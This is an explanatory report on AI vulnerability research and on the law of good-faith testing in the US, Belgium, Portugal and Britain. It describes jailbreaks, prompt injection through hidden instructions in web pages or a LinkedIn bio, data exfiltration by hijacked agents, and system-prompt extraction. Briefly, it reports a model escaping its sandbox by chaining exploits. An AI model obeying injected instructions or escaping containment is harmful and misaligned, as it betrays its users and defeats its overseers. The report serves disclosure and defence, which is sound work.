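# Safeguards and the test of good faith in AI vulnerability research

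## What AI vulnerability research is and how it can cause harm

AI vulnerability research is the search for weaknesses in artificial intelligence systems that someone could exploit to cause harm. A weakness counts as an AI vulnerability only if it is reproducible, so a single odd answer from a chatbot does not qualify. Much as attackers do, researchers try to get a model to answer requests that its developer wants it to refuse, or they try to take control of an AI agent, which is a model that can browse the web, send email or run code for its user. Products get safer when the findings reach someone who can act on them. But the researcher has also carried out a real attack, sometimes on a system that other people depend on, and now knows how to repeat it.

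### Who does the testing

This work is usually called red teaming. In computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to imitate an attacker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI researchers borrowed the term for a looser practice. AI red teaming covers many more kinds of flaw, and the outsiders who test released products may or may not have the developer's consent.

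Developers have their own red teams and also recruit outside testers. OpenAI selects its external testers by application, and CyberScoop reports that some of them contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. University groups publish research on attacks and defences. Nonprofits such as FAR.AI and Transluce test models independently, and security firms run contests that anyone can enter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models on a platform run by the firm Gray Swan. The firm has since repeated the contest several times with large developers and the British and US government AI institutes as partners, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

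The argument for outside testers is that developers should not grade their own work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) adds that companies advertised the safety of their models based on internal red teaming that outsiders could not check.

### What testers look for

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer built safeguards to block. Some jailbreaks are harmless, such as those that only make a chatbot rude. OpenAI (2026) said it would not pay for these when it launched a bug bounty for safety problems, a programme that pays outsiders to report them. Universal jailbreaks are more serious because they work across many harmful requests. FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

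In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A software developer tired of recruitment spam put such instructions in their LinkedIn bio. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* shows a recruiter's automated message that, as a result, opened with "My Lord" and continued in Old English. The same technique can make an AI agent act against its user's interests.

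Data leakage is the release of information that a system should keep private. The leaked information may include the model's training data, the developer's trade secrets, or the files and mail that an agent handles. A tester can check for leakage harmlessly by setting up their own mailbox, putting a fake password in it, and seeing whether a web page with hidden instructions gets the agent to send the password out. Security researchers call a planted fake secret a canary.

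Behavioural flaws are undesirable patterns in what a model says or does, such as flattery, bias and manipulation. For example, a flattering model might praise every poem its user writes, however bad. These flaws often have no specific technical fix.

Whether a finding is a behavioural flaw or a security vulnerability affects how a researcher should handle it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, sets three conditions for a security vulnerability. People must widely agree that the weakness is undesirable, malicious actors must be able to get meaningful help from it towards concrete, near-term harm, and a specific and feasible technical fix must exist. Transluce generally tells the developer about security vulnerabilities before it tells the public. Most safeguard weaknesses do not qualify, and only the most serious jailbreaks do, such as universal ones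 or those that unlock biological or hacking capabilities. For the other safeguard weaknesses, Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice.

Companies draw similar lines. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate a vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which often comes with a useful feature and needs protections around it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among the policies that dealt with AI flaws, 71% put prompt injection in scope, meaning that their permission to test covered it, and 27% did the same for jailbreaking. A researcher with a jailbreak to report therefore often had no advance permission to look for it.

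### Why rules made for software fit imperfectly

Under coordinated disclosure, an established practice in software security, a researcher first reports a flaw to those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed or announced time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) have backed something similar for AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported in September 2025 that they thought bug bounties could help the way disclosure helps ordinary software. Coordinated disclosure works best when the vendor can write a patch and every user can install it, but these conditions often don't hold for AI systems.

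A programmer can usually trace a software bug to particular lines of code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data shape a machine-learning model, so its weaknesses are often harder to pin down, even when they are easy to exploit. An attack can also work only some of the time. OpenAI's bounty accepts a hijacked agent as a valid finding if the attack works at least half the time.

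Prompt injection is an example of a vulnerability that is hard to fix completely. In SQL injection, an older, similar attack, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly apart. In December 2025, the NCSC's David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation, because they receive their instructions and the text they are working on as one stream and predict what comes next. Developers can train a model to favour the real instructions, or they can mark the untrusted text, but they may never stop every attack. David C therefore advises limiting the damage, for example by denying a model powerful tools while it reads email from strangers.

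Work from 2026 supports this view. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews defences and finds that they reduce the risk without solving the problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a researcher from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June.

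Jailbreaks look easier to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of attacks. Both test models and work outside the large developers; Gleave heads FAR.AI. They dispute Google's position that these fixes take long, cross-disciplinary work.

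Measurements suggest that fixes make attacks slower and more expensive but don't end them. By late 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although some took experts much longer to find than before. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. In July 2026, FAR.AI spent $58 to produce an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. It produced no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to do so. But five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

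One flaw may also affect several models, which makes it unclear whom to tell. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of their 41 test scenarios. That result may be inflated, because contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. Some attacks do not transfer between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes attacks tuned on small open models that failed against GPT-5.

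A flaw can affect more parties when products share a model. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one model's flaw could recur in dozens of products. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations. Their tool, FLARE-AI, prepares a single report for all of them, but so far only a few organisations receive reports through it.

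A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone can download a copy and keep it. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people switch. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Removing dangerous material from the training data helps, but UK AISI reported in October 2026 that for open-weight protein models this safeguard may not survive further training by a user. A researcher who waits for a patch before publishing may therefore be waiting for one that will never protect the copies already in circulation.

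The evidence needed to prove a flaw can also be harmful. A researcher can often show that a software bug is real by making the program do something trivial, but may have to obtain some weapons advice to show that a jailbreak unlocks it. Barton-Cooper did so in October 2025 and sent xAI a report with the chemical-weapon instructions blacked out, but received only an automated reply. Sexual images of children are even harder to handle as evidence because possessing them can be a crime whatever the motive. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the first step and sends people to the proper authorities instead of accepting it.

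Not everyone agrees that AI needs separate rules. Piao and colleagues describe an opposing view that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This argument works well for data leaks but gives less guidance on a chatbot that flatters its users, where nobody has broken into anything.

### When a researcher can do harm

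A test puts at risk the people whose data or systems the tester touches. For example, if a tester successfully tries the agent hijacking attack described earlier on a stranger's account instead of their own, the test itself breaches the stranger's privacy. Extracting training data carries a similar risk because, as Longpre and colleagues note, researchers have shown that models can leak private information. Tests of a model's hacking skills can threaten security more widely. FAR.AI mentions a leading developer's disclosure that an experimental model had combined several exploits to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

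After the test, the researcher holds material that others may want. A collection of working attacks would save a thief months of effort, and private records on a researcher's laptop still need protection. The organisers of Gray Swan's contest limited this exposure by restricting who received the attacks. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full collection to the British and US government institutes. They released to the public 95 attacks on the Qwen model that had failed against every closed model. Withholding a finding can also do harm, because users stay exposed to a flaw that nobody has reported.

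The main danger to public safety comes from publication. If a researcher posts a universal jailbreak on social media before the developer has blocked it, anyone can use it to seek instructions for a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Specialists call true information an information hazard if spreading it would foreseeably do more harm than good.

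Some researchers favour full disclosure, publishing a flaw and its details whether or not anyone has fixed it, partly because publicity can force a slow company to act. The case for openness is often stronger for behavioural flaws. Transluce considers whether public knowledge of a flaw would help consumers choose safer products without being much use to attackers. Researchers also disagree about how long to wait before publishing.

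### Three questions for every case

A test is authorised if the system's owner or the law permits it, and only within the scope of that permission. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers hijacked agents but excludes jailbreaks, so it may authorise one of a researcher's tests and not another. Some owners and legislatures also offer a safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that protects researchers from legal action if they meet stated conditions.

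Designing a test to avoid harm counts in a researcher's favour. Researchers can do this by using their own accounts and invented data, and by stopping at a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that shows a flaw is real. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy similarly allows researchers to take only the minimum steps needed to prove a problem.

Under the definition the US Justice Department adopted in 2022 for its own charging decisions, good-faith research depends on both how the researcher obtains a finding and how they use it. The use matters because a researcher who reports a flaw to the developer and one who sells it to criminals may have run the same test and left the same commands in the logs.

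## How US prosecutors and the Copyright Office define good faith

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, is the main federal hacking law in the United States. It criminalises accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* explains that the Act carries civil and criminal penalties, so a single security test can lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit or both. The Act has no exception for researchers, who for decades depended on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

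In May 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a written charging policy that federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy may have changed less than headlines suggested. According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, the department had long held this position informally, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* called the effect on real cases unclear.

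Researchers gained a definition they can plan a test around and a check on individual prosecutors. A prosecutor who wants to bring a CFAA charge must first consult the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS). If CCIPS advises against the charge, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official, and in some cases get the Deputy's approval.

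The policy still appears to be in force. In August 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the researchers' project disclose.io, described it as the department's written policy and reported no withdrawal. The department has archived its 2022 press release with a warning that the information may be outdated. The warning applies to the announcement, not the policy itself, but a researcher who plans to rely on the policy should check the current wording in section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors.

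### What the definition requires

The definition sets requirements for the purpose of the access, the manner of the test and the use of the results, and a researcher has to meet all three. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) says prosecutors should decline to prosecute if the available evidence shows that the person carried out good-faith research and intended to do so. The department's announcement doesn't list kinds of evidence, but the wording suggests what would count.

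The policy requires that the tester access the computer "solely" to look for, study or fix a security flaw in good faith. Someone who looks for a leak in a rival's chatbot and also copies the rival's customer list fails this requirement, even if the bug report is good. Prosecutors cannot observe a motive, so they would have to infer it from records. Useful records include a test plan written before the first login, messages to colleagues, and logs that show whether the tester kept to the suspected flaw or opened unrelated files.

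Researchers must carry out the test in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The word "designed" refers to precautions rather than results, so a test that crashes a fragile server may still qualify if the researcher was careful, while a reckless test may not qualify even if it hurts nobody. Latvia's Ministry of Defence proposed a rule closer to the reverse in July 2026. Under its draft, as *Policy Pulse* points out, a researcher could take every reasonable precaution and still lose protection if the system turned out to be too weak for the test. The American approach is more favourable to careful researchers, but they need to be able to show that they took care. For an AI test, the evidence could include a modest rate of requests and logs that end soon after the flaw appeared.

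The requirement on use is looser. The researcher must use the findings "primarily" to make that class of device or service safer, or to protect its users. The word "primarily" allows the researcher to gain a reputation, a publication or a bounty too. Because the benefit can go to a whole class of services, a paper that helps every chatbot developer might qualify even if the company whose model failed would rather it had not been published. The definition does not mention private reporting, but promptly reporting the findings to the developer is probably the clearest proof of protective use.

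The department's example of bad faith is a person who finds flaws in devices in order to extort the owners and calls this research. If the tester planned the demand from the start, they never accessed the system solely to test it. If they thought of it afterwards, the access may have been honest, but they are now using the finding to profit from the owners' exposure. A bug bounty is different because the company has offered to pay and the researcher threatens nothing if it declines. Publication deadlines are a closer case. A researcher who plans to publish in 90 days whatever happens is only setting a deadline, but it becomes a threat if they offer not to publish in return for payment. The policy advises prosecutors to consult CCIPS when they apply this part to particular facts.

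### Why breaking the terms of service is not enough

Developers' terms often forbid the work that independent testers do. Stanford HAI notes that company policies do not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. If breaking such terms were enough for a federal charge, much of the independent research on jailbreaks would be criminal.

Department of Justice policy rules out charging someone solely for violating an access restriction in a website's terms. The department applies the same reasoning to people who embellish a dating profile, use a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms, or check sports scores at work.

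The Justice Department's policy builds on *Van Buren v. United States*, the 2021 case in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The department therefore focuses on people who have no authorisation to use a computer, and on people who are authorised to use one part of it but knowingly access another, such as other users' emails.

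Many AI testers would therefore not need to prove good faith to avoid a charge. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account has broken a contract but has probably not accessed anything off limits. The good-faith definition matters most when testers access an account, file or system they had no right to open.

A breach of terms is harder to distinguish from unauthorised access when a company has added a technical barrier. According to Mondaq, the department's comments on the policy stress that technical barriers, as well as contractual limits, matter in deciding whether someone has exceeded their authorisation. Getting past a filter that stops a model from describing a poison looks more like a breach of terms, because the filter, unlike a login page, doesn't guard a separate part of the computer. Bans are less clear, because a company that closes a tester's account can argue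 that it has withdrawn all permission, and that using a new account under another name is therefore unauthorised access.

A tester cannot pass responsibility to an AI agent either. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity's Comet browser, which includes an AI agent, off Amazon's site. *Policy Pulse* reported that the court treated the agent as a tool and thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers, because the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses them. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction and limited its holding to the CFAA and California's equivalent law. But the same reasoning would make a researcher who launches an automated attack tool responsible for which systems it accesses.

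### What the policy leaves open

The policy binds only federal prosecutors. A researcher whom they charge anyway cannot use it as a defence in court, and it does not protect anyone from civil suits (Krebs on Security, 2022). A company that dislikes a finding can still sue the researcher under the CFAA or for breach of contract. State prosecutors can apply their own computer crime laws, and states can also bring civil cases, as California did when it sued OpenAI.

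The policy also covers only CFAA charges, so it would not help a researcher whose evidence is illegal to possess, for example. And it is easier to change than a statute because the department can replace it without a vote in Congress, as it did when it replaced its 2014 charging policy with this one.

The word "security" may be the most awkward limit for AI research, because the definition protects work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". Research on a prompt injection that steals a user's mail clearly fits, but a test of whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women, or produces sexual images on request, may not.

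A bias tester who works through their own account should still be safe from a federal charge, because the rule on terms of service applies whatever the tester is looking for. A tester who needs more access than that may not be protected. If a researcher enters an employer's hiring system without permission to see how it scores Black applicants, prosecutors could decide that discrimination is not a security flaw, even if the purpose is admirable and the method careful. The same question came up in copyright law two years after the policy appeared.

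### The Copyright Office's 2024 ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. AI systems contain software that copyright may protect, so researchers worried that bypassing a chatbot's safeguards would count as circumvention. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had one of these exemptions.

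Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another exemption so that researchers could bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters, including the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, wanted it to cover "AI trustworthiness" more broadly, including discrimination and toxic output. Opponents argued that an exemption this broad could cover any device containing AI, including Blu-ray players.

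The Register recommended refusal in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian's final rule, published in the Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), followed that recommendation and took effect on October 28, 2024.

The Register's recommendation calls the research valuable and probably not an infringement of copyright. But petitioners must show that section 1201 is hindering their work, or will in the next three years, and the Register found that it was not. The obstacle was the companies that run the AI services, which can suspend an account or change a model regardless of copyright law.

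To reach that finding, the Register had to decide whether common testing methods count as circumvention. Under section 1201, a technical measure controls access if a user ordinarily has to supply information, or apply a process or treatment, to gain access. A person circumvents it by avoiding, bypassing, removing or disabling it without the copyright owner's authority. The U.S. Copyright Office applied these definitions to three kinds of barrier.

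A password system is a classic access control, so a researcher who hacked one could breach section 1201. But a banned researcher who opens a new account is using a valid login, and most federal district courts to consider the point have held that using a valid login is not circumvention, even without permission.

**Rate limits** cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. The Register found that they do not control access in the statutory sense, because they require users only to hold back, not to supply anything. Some researchers waited longer after each error message, a method that OpenAI's own documentation explains and that is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it. Others switched between IP addresses. The Register thought this was probably not circumvention either, but had little evidence.

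Safeguards against harmful output include filters on inputs and outputs, hidden instructions to the model, and training that teaches it to refuse. None of them works like a lock, because an almost endless variety of prompts will pass. In one study that the Register cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even without an attack. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other, and any penalty comes from the company's reading of its terms. The Register took a similar view of fine-tuning, in which a user trains a model further on their own data, because it can weaken the model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it to.

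There was also little evidence that section 1201 had harmed research. Researchers in one study left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because its owner, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. They did not report that fear of section 1201 had stopped them from getting round the suspensions. A researcher whom the image service Midjourney had banned twice opened two more accounts and finished the project, and the Register found no sign that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim. Longpre and colleagues warned of a chilling effect on research but gave no example of a project that section 1201 had stopped.

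The objection that petitioners had no concrete case to show is a little hard on the researchers, since people who never start a project seldom leave a record of it. The Register accepted that petitioners need not always produce a threatening letter, but thought the lack of any concrete case mattered when a legal claim looked so unlikely to succeed. In the recommendation, the Register also pointed out that an exemption might have worked against researchers by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law, when they probably were not.

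### How far researchers can rely on the ruling

Supporters of the petition treated the refusal as a partial success. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* and HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* both present it as confirmation that using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban and bypassing rate limits do not violate section 1201.

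Both went too far by including prompt injection in the list. The Register's analysis of safeguards covers jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning, but not attacks on another person's agent. The Register also qualified the findings heavily, with phrases such as "on this record", and noted that the Office was not approving the practice of opening new accounts. A court could give the findings weight but would not have to follow them.

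The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Register on these petitions, agreed with the U.S. Copyright Office about accounts and rate limits. But it argued that a researcher does circumvent an access control by using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that its developer has trained it not to reveal. The Office rejected this argument. It is still more plausible for a system prompt than for an ordinary jailbreak, because the researcher obtains a text that already existed and that the developer meant to keep private. Testers who extract system prompts should therefore feel less legally secure than those who only get a chatbot to produce offensive language.

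NTIA also asked the Register to extend the existing security exemption to AI research. That exemption, like the Justice Department's policy, refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", and NTIA suggested that biased or discriminatory output might count as one. The Register declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. A wider reading would not have helped much anyway, because the exemption covers only devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or systems whose owner or operator has agreed to the test. It would not cover someone who tests a commercial chatbot in violation of its terms.

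No federal body has settled whether bias research counts as security research. In April 2024 the head of CCIPS, the office that prosecutors must consult before they bring a CFAA charge, wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. The letter suggests that the Justice Department's specialists would be sympathetic to a careful bias tester, but it does not change the charging policy.

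The Register suggested that Congress might want to act, and encouraged researchers to return in the next rulemaking if they could show that section 1201 was affecting their work. In that rulemaking, now under way, the Office has sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must file their first evidence by December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office's overview names only one class, on repair, so it is unclear from the overview whether any of the others covers AI research.

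The existing security exemption looks safer. Blaze and Bellovin asked the Office to keep it in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, and the September 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse* lists three other petitions to do the same. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, which drew serious opposition. Renewed exemptions will last until October 2030.

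### Three testers under both rules

A hypothetical company has a chatbot that stores its customers' files. The company's terms forbid any attempt to bypass its safeguards, and it has not authorised any outside testing. Three people test the chatbot anyway.

Ana jailbreaks a company's AI model through her own account and gets it to write a convincing phishing email. She sends the company a report with most of the email blacked out. Ana has broken the terms of service, which is not enough for a federal charge. If a prosecutor argued that the safeguards were a technical barrier, her report and her restraint would support a claim of good faith. On the Register's reasoning, she has not breached section 1201 either. The company can still close her account. If it does and Ana opens another, she probably still does not breach section 1201, but her position under the CFAA gets worse because the company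 has now told her to stay out.

Ben suspects that the chatbot can be made to show one customer's files to another. To prove it, he gets it to display a stranger's tax return, then reports the leak the same day. This is close to the department's own example of reading other users' emails, so Ben has to rely on the good-faith definition. His purpose and his use of the finding may satisfy it, but his method is a problem because he could have opened a second account, put a made-up tax return in it and tried to read that. A prosecutor might forgive one file, especially if Ben closed it at once and kept no copy, but would find 200 files much harder to excuse.

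Under section 1201, Ben may have circumvented an access control if he broke the login system to reach the file. If he typed an ordinary prompt, the Register's reasoning suggests that he did not. Either way, section 1201 gives the stranger little protection, because it covers copyright and not privacy.

Cleo finds the same leak using two accounts of her own and invented files, as Ben should have done. She then tells the company that she will publish the method unless it pays her $50,000. Section 1201 may not apply to her, since the Register's analysis depends on the technique, not the motive. She has also exposed nobody's data, so prosecutors might struggle to show that she entered anything off limits. But she cannot call this good-faith research, and prosecutors can use extortion laws, which the 2022 policy does not affect. If she had instead reported the leak and asked whether the company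 paid bounties, her two accounts and logs would have been good evidence in her favour.

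## Conditions for researchers in Belgian, Portuguese and British law

Belgian and Portuguese statutes protect researchers who access a system without permission if they meet a list of conditions, some with deadlines measured in hours. American researchers depend instead on a charging policy that the Justice Department can withdraw. The British government has promised a defence, but Parliament hasn't passed one.

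### Belgium

Belgium's law of April 26, 2024 allows anyone to look for flaws in a computer system in the country without asking its owner, as long as they follow a set procedure. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), the national authority that receives the reports, sets out the conditions in guidance last updated in August 2025. A researcher who meets all of them has a justification for acts that would otherwise be crimes, such as unauthorised access and intercepting communications. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), the 2024 law narrowed the protection from a general exemption to a list of specific offences, so breaking into an office to reach a server is still a crime.

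The researcher must act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm. The CCB's main example of bad intent is trying to make money from the finding, whether from the owner or anyone else, unless the parties agreed on a reward beforehand. A tester who politely asks a company for a bounty it never offered could lose protection in Belgium, but has probably done nothing wrong under the US policy. The CCB also suggests that testers show their good intentions by identifying themselves during the test, for example in a header (a line of text sent with each request to a website).

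Every step must be necessary to prove that the flaw exists, and proportionate to that aim. Depending on the context, a researcher may be allowed to enter a system, copy data or possess hacking tools. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB) is likely to consider malware, phishing, password theft, deleting data and flooding a server with traffic disproportionate. If a small demonstration is enough, the researcher must not go on to explore how far the flaw could be exploited.

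The researcher must send a simple notice to both the organisation responsible and the CCB within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability. A full report, with precise steps to reproduce the flaw, must follow within 72 hours of the discovery. Both time limits run from when the researcher should reasonably have known of the flaw, after a reasonable period for checking it. Anyone who misses a deadline loses the protection, so the CCB recommends keeping logs to prove when each step took place.

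Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* explains that a tester who works within a company's own disclosure policy already has its authorisation and so can skip the notice to the CCB, but it advises notifying the authorities if there is any doubt. Testing a sensitive body requires a prior written agreement with that body. Sensitive bodies include the police, the intelligence services, the main nuclear sites and the CCB itself.

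Researchers may not publish details that identify the flaw, the affected system or its owner without the consent of the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB). They can still discuss that type of flaw in general terms. To publish more, they make a formal request, and the CCB weighs how severe the flaw is, how easily others could find it and whether the owner has fixed it. If the CCB has not decided after 90 days, the researcher may assume it has no objection. It is unusual for a government body to have this much power over publication. Researchers who believe that only publicity will make a slow company fix a flaw would have to persuade the CCB first.

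The CCB can review whether someone has followed the rules, but only the judicial authorities can decide whether they have. A researcher who thinks copying ten records was proportionate may therefore learn later that a court disagrees.

The law also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit. A flaw that makes a chatbot leak files clearly fits this definition, but bias probably doesn't. Jailbreaks are less clear-cut, so a tester who wants legal protection for one should be ready to explain how an attacker could use it.

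### Portugal

Portugal amended its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published on December 4, 2025. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* calls the new provision, Article 8-A, a safe harbour. The decree took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cibersecurity*.

ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) explains that acts such as unauthorised access and data interception may go unpunished in Portugal if the researcher acts solely to identify vulnerabilities and strengthen security. The researcher must not have created the flaw and may not seek any economic advantage beyond normal pay for professional work. A security firm's employee can therefore draw a salary while testing, but it is less clear whether an independent researcher could accept a reward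 that the system's owner offers afterwards.

Portugal bans certain methods outright, whereas under the Belgian guidance, what is allowed mostly depends on what is proportionate in context. The banned methods include denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, as well as phishing and other social engineering, password theft, malware and deliberate changes to data. Even with a permitted method, the researcher may do only what is needed to find the flaw and must not interrupt the service.

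Neither country's list was written with chatbots in mind. Prompt injection works on a model in a similar way to social engineering, but social engineering normally means deceiving a person, which favours the researcher. However, if the hidden instructions are in an email that a stranger also reads, the test starts to resemble phishing.

A Portuguese researcher must report the flaw immediately to the system's owner, to whoever is responsible for any personal data involved, and to the National Cybersecurity Centre (CNCS). Unlike Belgium's 24-hour limit, "immediately" gives the researcher no exact deadline. The researcher must notify the CNCS even when the owner has agreed to the test.

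In Portugal, researchers must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed. This works well for ordinary software, where a patch usually has a clear date. Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so the ten days might never start. A researcher could then argue that the article lets them keep strangers' files indefinitely, although data protection law would still limit this. Belgium's rule suits AI better because it ties deletion to reporting. Researchers must delete data within a reasonable time after reporting the flaw, and personal data as soon as the reporting procedure ends, unless legal proceedings require them to keep it.

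### Why Britain has no defence

Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they use a computer intending to access a program or data, knowing they have no authority to do so. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage or a dishonest purpose. A good motive is not a defence, though it may persuade prosecutors not to charge or a judge to be lenient.

The Act is broad because of the case that prompted it. In the mid-1980s, hackers and a technology journalist broke into Prestel, British Telecom's early online information service, as a peer recalled in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Use and Access Bill HL* (2024). Prosecutors charged two people under forgery law, but the courts overturned their convictions because that law did not fit what they had done. Parliament responded by making it an offence for anyone to enter a computer without permission. Independent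 security research was hardly a profession at the time, and the Act included no public interest defence.

Campaigners have been asking for reform of the UK's Computer Misuse Act since at least January 2020, according to a Computer Weekly timeline. The home secretary announced a review in May 2021, and a cross-party group of peers proposed an amendment the following year. Computing's *Government rejects latest bid to reform UK's outdated Computer Misuse Act* reports that the science minister, Patrick Vallance, opposed another attempt in the House of Lords.

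The government changed its position in December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who "meet certain safeguards". CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) welcomed this as the most significant movement on the Computer Misuse Act in decades. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for legislation, included the reform in a new National Security Bill.

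The details of the proposed British defence disappointed many of the people who had campaigned for it. According to sources briefed on the plans, cited in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, it would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before they could confirm that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals, hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, and carry out the tests personally. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the workforce, held that accreditation. The proposals did not address AI agents that test systems on their own, so it was unclear whether an accredited researcher who used one would qualify.

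On December 9, 2026 the government launched its National Cyber Action Plan. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) says that the plan will introduce a statutory defence so that cyber security companies can test organisations' defences "without fear of prosecution". The reference to "companies" suggests that the defence may not cover academics and hobbyists, but the plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply, according to Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) notes that the government had not yet published the bill, so the narrow version reported in May may have changed. For now, researchers in Britain have no more protection than they had in 1990.

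### Would criminals use the defence?

The main argument for a defence is that fear of breaking the law prevents research. Written evidence published by UK Parliament cites a 2023 survey in which 71% of threat intelligence researchers, who study attackers and their methods, worried about breaking the Act by accident. It also reports that two-thirds of respondents to a Home Office call for evidence thought the Act gave legitimate work too little protection. These figures come from people with an interest in reform, and they measure worry rather than abandoned projects. However, The Record reports that some British firms send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws, which suggests that the worry affects their work.

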